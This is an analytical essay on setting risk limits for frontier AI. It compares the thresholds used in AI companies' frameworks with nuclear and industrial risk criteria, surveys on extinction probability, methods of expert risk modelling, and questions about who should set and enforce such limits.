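In early 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, held a workshop on thresholds at the summit in France. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Humane Intelligence and SaferAI, which assess AI systems and their risks, also took part. The OECD did not name the nuclear or aviation bodies that attended.

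Participants doubted that the precise probabilities used in older industries could simply be applied to AI. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from, and people can use them for almost anything. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed.

The answer is fair about novelty, since HSE set limits for reactors of a type that had never operated in Britain. But its analysts had failure rates for the parts, and a reactor does one job in one place. The wide range of uses for AI models is a harder problem than their novelty, because a developer cannot list in advance everything that millions of users might try.

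The participants also agreed that a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and that it is difficult to translate between levels of capability and levels of risk. They noticed that most developers had chosen much the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. Some took this as an emerging consensus, but others warned of groupthink. The warning is reasonable because AI companies read each other's policies and may not have chosen these dangers independently.

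Workshop participants acknowledged that every threshold contains a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide this judgement. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public all to have a continuing part in setting thresholds, though the OECD did not list the public among the groups at the workshop.

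## Which justifications could support a risk limit for frontier AI

The thresholds that AI companies use already imply some tolerance for risk, and several groups have proposed stating it openly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the first full statement of the idea in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommended that a company set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, use it to identify which capabilities would be too dangerous, and make most of its decisions by testing for those capabilities. Unlike HSE's upper limits, this probability would inform decisions but not determine them, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough.

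### The proposals so far

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. For weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as the scientific literature. They would like thresholds to include a probability too, but they leave the percentage blank in their example, a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". They ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a wide margin for error. For a model that anyone will be able to download and modify, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the abilities of a human expert.

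Bloomfield and Rushby, two engineers who work on safety-critical systems such as flight control, say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that the tolerability of AI risks is "not sufficiently elaborated". They think the Seoul commitments concentrate on catastrophes caused by malicious users, and that nobody has explained how these were chosen over other dangers. A minor risk may become intolerable even without a malicious user if a mediocre system does a job slightly badly in millions of workplaces. They regard the level of tolerable risk as a social and political question about who bears the danger and who benefits, and cite HSE's 2001 document as an account of how a regulator decides it.

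American regulators certify whole aircraft, not the software on its own, because the danger depends on what the software controls. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so a limit on its risk is incomplete until someone specifies who will have access to it and what they will use it for.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, made the most detailed attempt to supply numbers. They want a common minimum for all companies, so that none can gain an advantage by choosing a weaker threshold. For cyberattacks, they calculate the expected damage. For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose watching for a jump in the rate of progress but do not estimate any harm.

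None of these proposals states a maximum probability for human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes closest by examining how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A limit set this way would be a utility criterion in HSE's sense, because it would rise with the expected benefits. HSE's upper boundary was supposed to apply regardless of the benefits, so it needs a different justification.

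### What the older figures would allow

The Dutch limit for individual risk, 1 in a million a year, would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year if it were applied to all 8 billion people on earth. The British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow 800,000.

If the danger is a single event that kills everyone, each person's risk is the probability of that event. The Dutch figure would permit a 1 in a million chance of extinction every year, or about 1 in 10,000 over a century. The British figure would permit about 1 in 100 over a century. A limit on individual risk treats extinction the same as scattered accidents with the same expected deaths, though most people would surely want more protection against extinction.

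An FN limit line distinguishes them, though nobody designed one for this purpose. Extending HSE's criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years with a slope of 1 gives a line of 0.01/N, and the Dutch line is 0.001/N².

| Older figure | Highest yearly probability of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| British individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch individual limit | 1 in a million |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended | 1 in 800 billion |
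| Dutch societal-risk line, extended | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The strictest and loosest of these differ by a factor of more than a billion billion, so we cannot derive a single figure for extinction by comparing older limits. The two lowest are also unusable, because the universe is only about 14 billion years old and no test or calculation could show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 800 billion. HSE doubted whether its criterion was valid even for a burst dam, and applying it to extinction multiplies the number of deaths by 160 million. Extinction also differs in kind from a very large accident, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from it.

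Comparison with industrial limits does support an upper bound on the risk from frontier AI. If British society will not let a chemical works expose a neighbour to a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, it is hard to see why an AI company may expose that neighbour to a higher one. The neighbour's claim to protection is no weaker because everyone else is exposed too. The same fairness argument worked for existing sites comparable to Canvey. In both cases it supports a ceiling but does not show that a risk just below that ceiling is tolerable.

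The bound may already matter. In a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one version of a question asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

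This version set no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, 5 per cent is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the British limit for the public. Some of that probability is for disempowerment, which might not kill anyone, and respondents gave their opinions without using a common method. But if the median is roughly right, even the loosest limit in the table would not allow the AI industry to continue as it is.

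### What could replace failure data

Models that help someone make a weapon have no record of failures like the one HSE's analysts had for reactor parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on structured expert judgement instead, which the nuclear industry also uses where data are missing. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts describe a scenario, such as a gang that breaks into a company's computers and demands a ransom.
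2. They divide the risk into quantities, including the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, and estimate these without AI.
3. For each quantity they choose an indicator of AI ability, such as the score on a test of hacking skills.
4. Experts estimate what the quantity would be at each level of ability. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
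5. The experts compare and discuss their answers, revise them, and the analysts combine the results into an overall estimate.

AI risk estimates depend mostly on expert judgement, unlike those for nuclear power, but they can improve as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from the experts' opinion and adjust it when a new model is tested. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure.

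Expert judgment is also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack, but there were so few suitable experts that a human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Language models simulated the panel for the others. This may be a reasonable way to develop a method, but a regulator would struggle to defend a limit on AI risk if AI systems had supplied the estimates. The shortage also makes expert endorsement a weaker justification for a limit, because the few people qualified to review an estimate may be the ones who made it.

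A few enormous attacks may account for much of the expected harm, so the harm in ordinary years is weak evidence of the average.

Anterola and colleagues show what such a model can deliver. They begin with a published estimate that cybercrime would cause about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide without AI. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, then assume how far a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would increase the number of attempts and, for less skilled attackers, the chance of success. If the public could use such a model freely through the company's servers, the added damage comes to $67.9 billion a year. Changing an assumption changes the result a great deal:

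| Assumption | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion |
| Damage without AI is $100 billion, the low end of its 90 per cent range | $13.6 billion |
| Damage without AI is $1 trillion, the high end | $136 billion |
| Better defences cancel all the added damage from phishing and other mass attacks | $18.3 billion |

The figure in every row is far above the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference. In the central case, safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. They make strong claims only about public access. Whether a model restricted to vetted customers would pass depends on how well companies check identities and block misuse, and Anterola and colleagues had to use their own assumptions about both. They describe all their inputs as illustrative, and they did not carry the uncertainty in each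 one through to the total.

The $1 billion figure is less well justified than the calculation. It comes from California's and New York's definitions of a catastrophic incident, but neither legislature decided that a model may do $1 billion of damage every year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the figure as a rough reference, but a company required to meet it could fairly ask who chose it as a limit.

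The proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. It does not use the dollar figures. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A shared trigger would have treated the two models alike. Instead, OpenAI had a cyber threshold and introduced safeguards, while Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no such threshold.

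Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the matter. But the statistical method they specify always gives a lower end above zero after a single success, so one lucky attempt would still be enough. This errs on the side of caution. It also means that the most detailed numerical proposal ends up with a capability threshold, which is justified on the grounds that models have visibly become able to do something new.

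They found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplied the chances of success at each stage. Models mainly help with information, but some stages require materials and practical laboratory skill, so the chance of completing all six may stay very low.

A model that helps only with the stages that depend on information can still raise expected deaths substantially. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raises the chance of getting through those stages from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, and the chance of getting through the rest stays at 1 in 10,000. The overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. That is still small, but expected deaths are five times higher, and a pandemic could kill millions. There is also no agreed way to test how much AI helps with two of the later stages, which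 have the worst potential consequences.

### False precision and figures that are made to pass

A company that needs a risk estimate below a limit has a reason to produce a low one, and Koessler and colleagues include this incentive among their arguments against risk thresholds. The company can get a low estimate without inventing anything. If it multiplies estimates for six stages and each is 30 per cent too low, the result is less than an eighth of the true value (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

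Honestly reported risk figures can also mislead if they leave out the chance that the assessment is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a system's estimated safety from the confidence that the estimate deserves. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in a million, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the developer is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the developer is wrong. Reducing the calculated risk from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would hardly change the overall risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think that current methods, such as paying experts to attack a model, give very low confidence because nobody understands in detail how the models work.

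Raman and colleagues suggest requiring the upper end of the estimate's range, rather than the average, to lie below the limit. Greater uncertainty would then make the limit harder for a developer to meet. This helps only if someone other than the developer checks the range, since the developer could make it too narrow.

A second reply is that a developer that refuses to state a number still has a tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer, whose cyber threshold has the same wording as Google DeepMind's, a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The developer promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining it. The evaluation accepted that the science is immature, but pointed out that the company must be working with some tolerance and could publish it.

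These replies justify publishing a figure, but they don't justify letting a company release a model because its own calculation falls below that figure. A published figure lets outsiders compare the risks that companies assume. Prescribing one method, as the Dutch did, would make the companies' results comparable, but in AI it would be premature to fix a method that its developers still call illustrative. Under any version, analysts may also come to concentrate on the dangers to which they can assign a meaningful probability, as Raman and colleagues warn.

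### Who could question a developer

Public inquiries are too slow to hold one for every model. The Sizewell inquiry sat for more than two years, while OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. An inquiry into the risk limit itself could take that long, because a limit should outlast the models it covers. Objectors could ask developers how they derived their thresholds and what probability of disaster those thresholds imply, as opponents of Hinkley Point C could ask HSE about its figures.

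No existing forum does all of this. The EU's AI Office receives companies' reasons privately, and the OECD's consultation did not include cross-examination of developers. Companies also needed the decision that followed a planning inquiry, so they had to attend and answer questions.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that technology companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that should be made democratically. They think these groups use an arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify looser standards, particularly for military systems, than those applied to other dangerous technology. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk.

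The principle is good, but the history doesn't fit it neatly. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 in 10,000 a year, based on a comparison with everyday risks. HSE uses the same limit for the public. Khlaaf and Myers West write that American thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but the British ones came mostly from experts and officials.

Part of an inquiry could take place on paper. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to set out their argument for safety in a structured form that also records doubts about it. Developers must answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and critics can submit a case for the opposite conclusion. This would suit AI, where experts disagree about basic facts. It would come close to cross-examination only if people outside the company wrote the opposing case and had enough money to do it properly,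 unlike the objectors at Sizewell. Some evidence, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon, would have to stay secret, so the public could not examine it.

### What surveys have asked

A direct way to find out how much risk the public would accept is to ask people, but surveys about extinction from AI have tended not to include this question. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a questionnaire with questions about how likely AI is to lead to extinction "in the next decade or two", whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or stop indefinitely, and whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks. Respondents could answer all of these without saying what probability of extinction they would tolerate.

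The answer format would also be too coarse for that question, because respondents move a slider up from zero in steps of 1 per cent. The lowest answer above zero, 1 per cent over twenty years, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is again five times the British limit for the public.

A limit based on a survey would also depend on who was asked and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before a public event at Harvard University, audience members put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend, and their question was worded slightly differently from the researchers' and offered ranges instead of a free answer. And someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent has not thereby agreed to run it, just as the residents of Canvey did not accept the refineries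 by believing that they were dangerous.

A useful survey would describe the benefits, who would receive them, and what people would give up by waiting. Even then, many respondents might give conditions instead of a number, as participants in HSE's focus groups on major hazards did when they asked for expert inspectors and unannounced visits.

### People outside the developer's country

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set a limit. Most experts also seem to think companies should not set it themselves. In a 2024 survey that Raman and colleagues cite, 51 to 78 per cent of experts, depending on the risk or measure, wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

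However, a national regulator or legislature answers only to its own country, and Koessler and colleagues note that the harm may occur anywhere in the world. Several of the leading developers are based in the United States, but about 96 per cent of people live elsewhere. Canvey's residents had an MP, whereas someone in Nairobi has no representative in the legislature that regulates an American developer.

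Countries may also need different protection. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country could withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic for a poorer one. The same $1 billion limit on damage would therefore protect Americans better than Malawians.

Foreign governments can keep a model out of their own markets. This protects their people from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not from a pandemic that someone in another country starts with the model's help. For such dangers, they would need a say in the limit that applies where the developer is based. The 27 nations that agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds could have been a start, though they too would have represented only some of the people at risk. Requiring every government to agree would give each one a veto, the same problem Hansson found with requiring consent from every neighbour of a factory.

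Until there is an agreement, the best available principle may be the Dutch one of equal protection. A legislature could set the same maximum individual risk for people abroad as for its own voters. People abroad would not have consented, but they would have a published standard to hold that government to, as residents of Groningen did when the court asked the minister about his standard.

### Reducing the risk without a licensing body

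ALARP would be an extremely demanding duty if applied to extinction. Suppose that delaying a model for some months would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in a million, averting 8,000 expected deaths. At the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001, the delay would be worth £8 billion. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the company would have to delay the model even if doing so cost £80 billion.

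But no one can measure a risk reduction of 1 in a million. If the company assumed 1 in a billion instead, it would have to accept a cost of only £80 million. An operator that makes the estimate, values the benefit and judges the result decides for itself what the duty requires. HSE usually relies on good practice instead of such calculations, but there is little good practice for new hazards.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Raman and colleagues call comparison with existing models a slippery slope. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, yet every company can say that it added little. ALARP, by contrast, is meant to reduce risk.

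*Affirmative safety* (2024) would require developers to provide positive evidence that risks are below a limit, as designers of American reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. British law already places the burden of proof on the operator. Both approaches require someone with the power to reject the evidence. Anterola and colleagues find that no body has that power over a shared AI threshold. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for choosing a weak one. Anterola and colleagues see the EU's code or a successor to California's law as possible ways to establish that power.

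An independent body would need to license frontier AI only for risks that inspectors and courts could not handle. Most British factories have no licence from HSE, and ALARP works there because inspectors can order improvements and courts can decide afterwards whether an employer did enough. Something similar could work for AI harms that are limited and leave people able to sue, such as fraud or a small cyberattack. It could not work for a disaster that destroys the developer, the courts or everyone who might bring a claim. For that risk, the body would have to judge the evidence before the model is trained or released, and be able to refuse permission.
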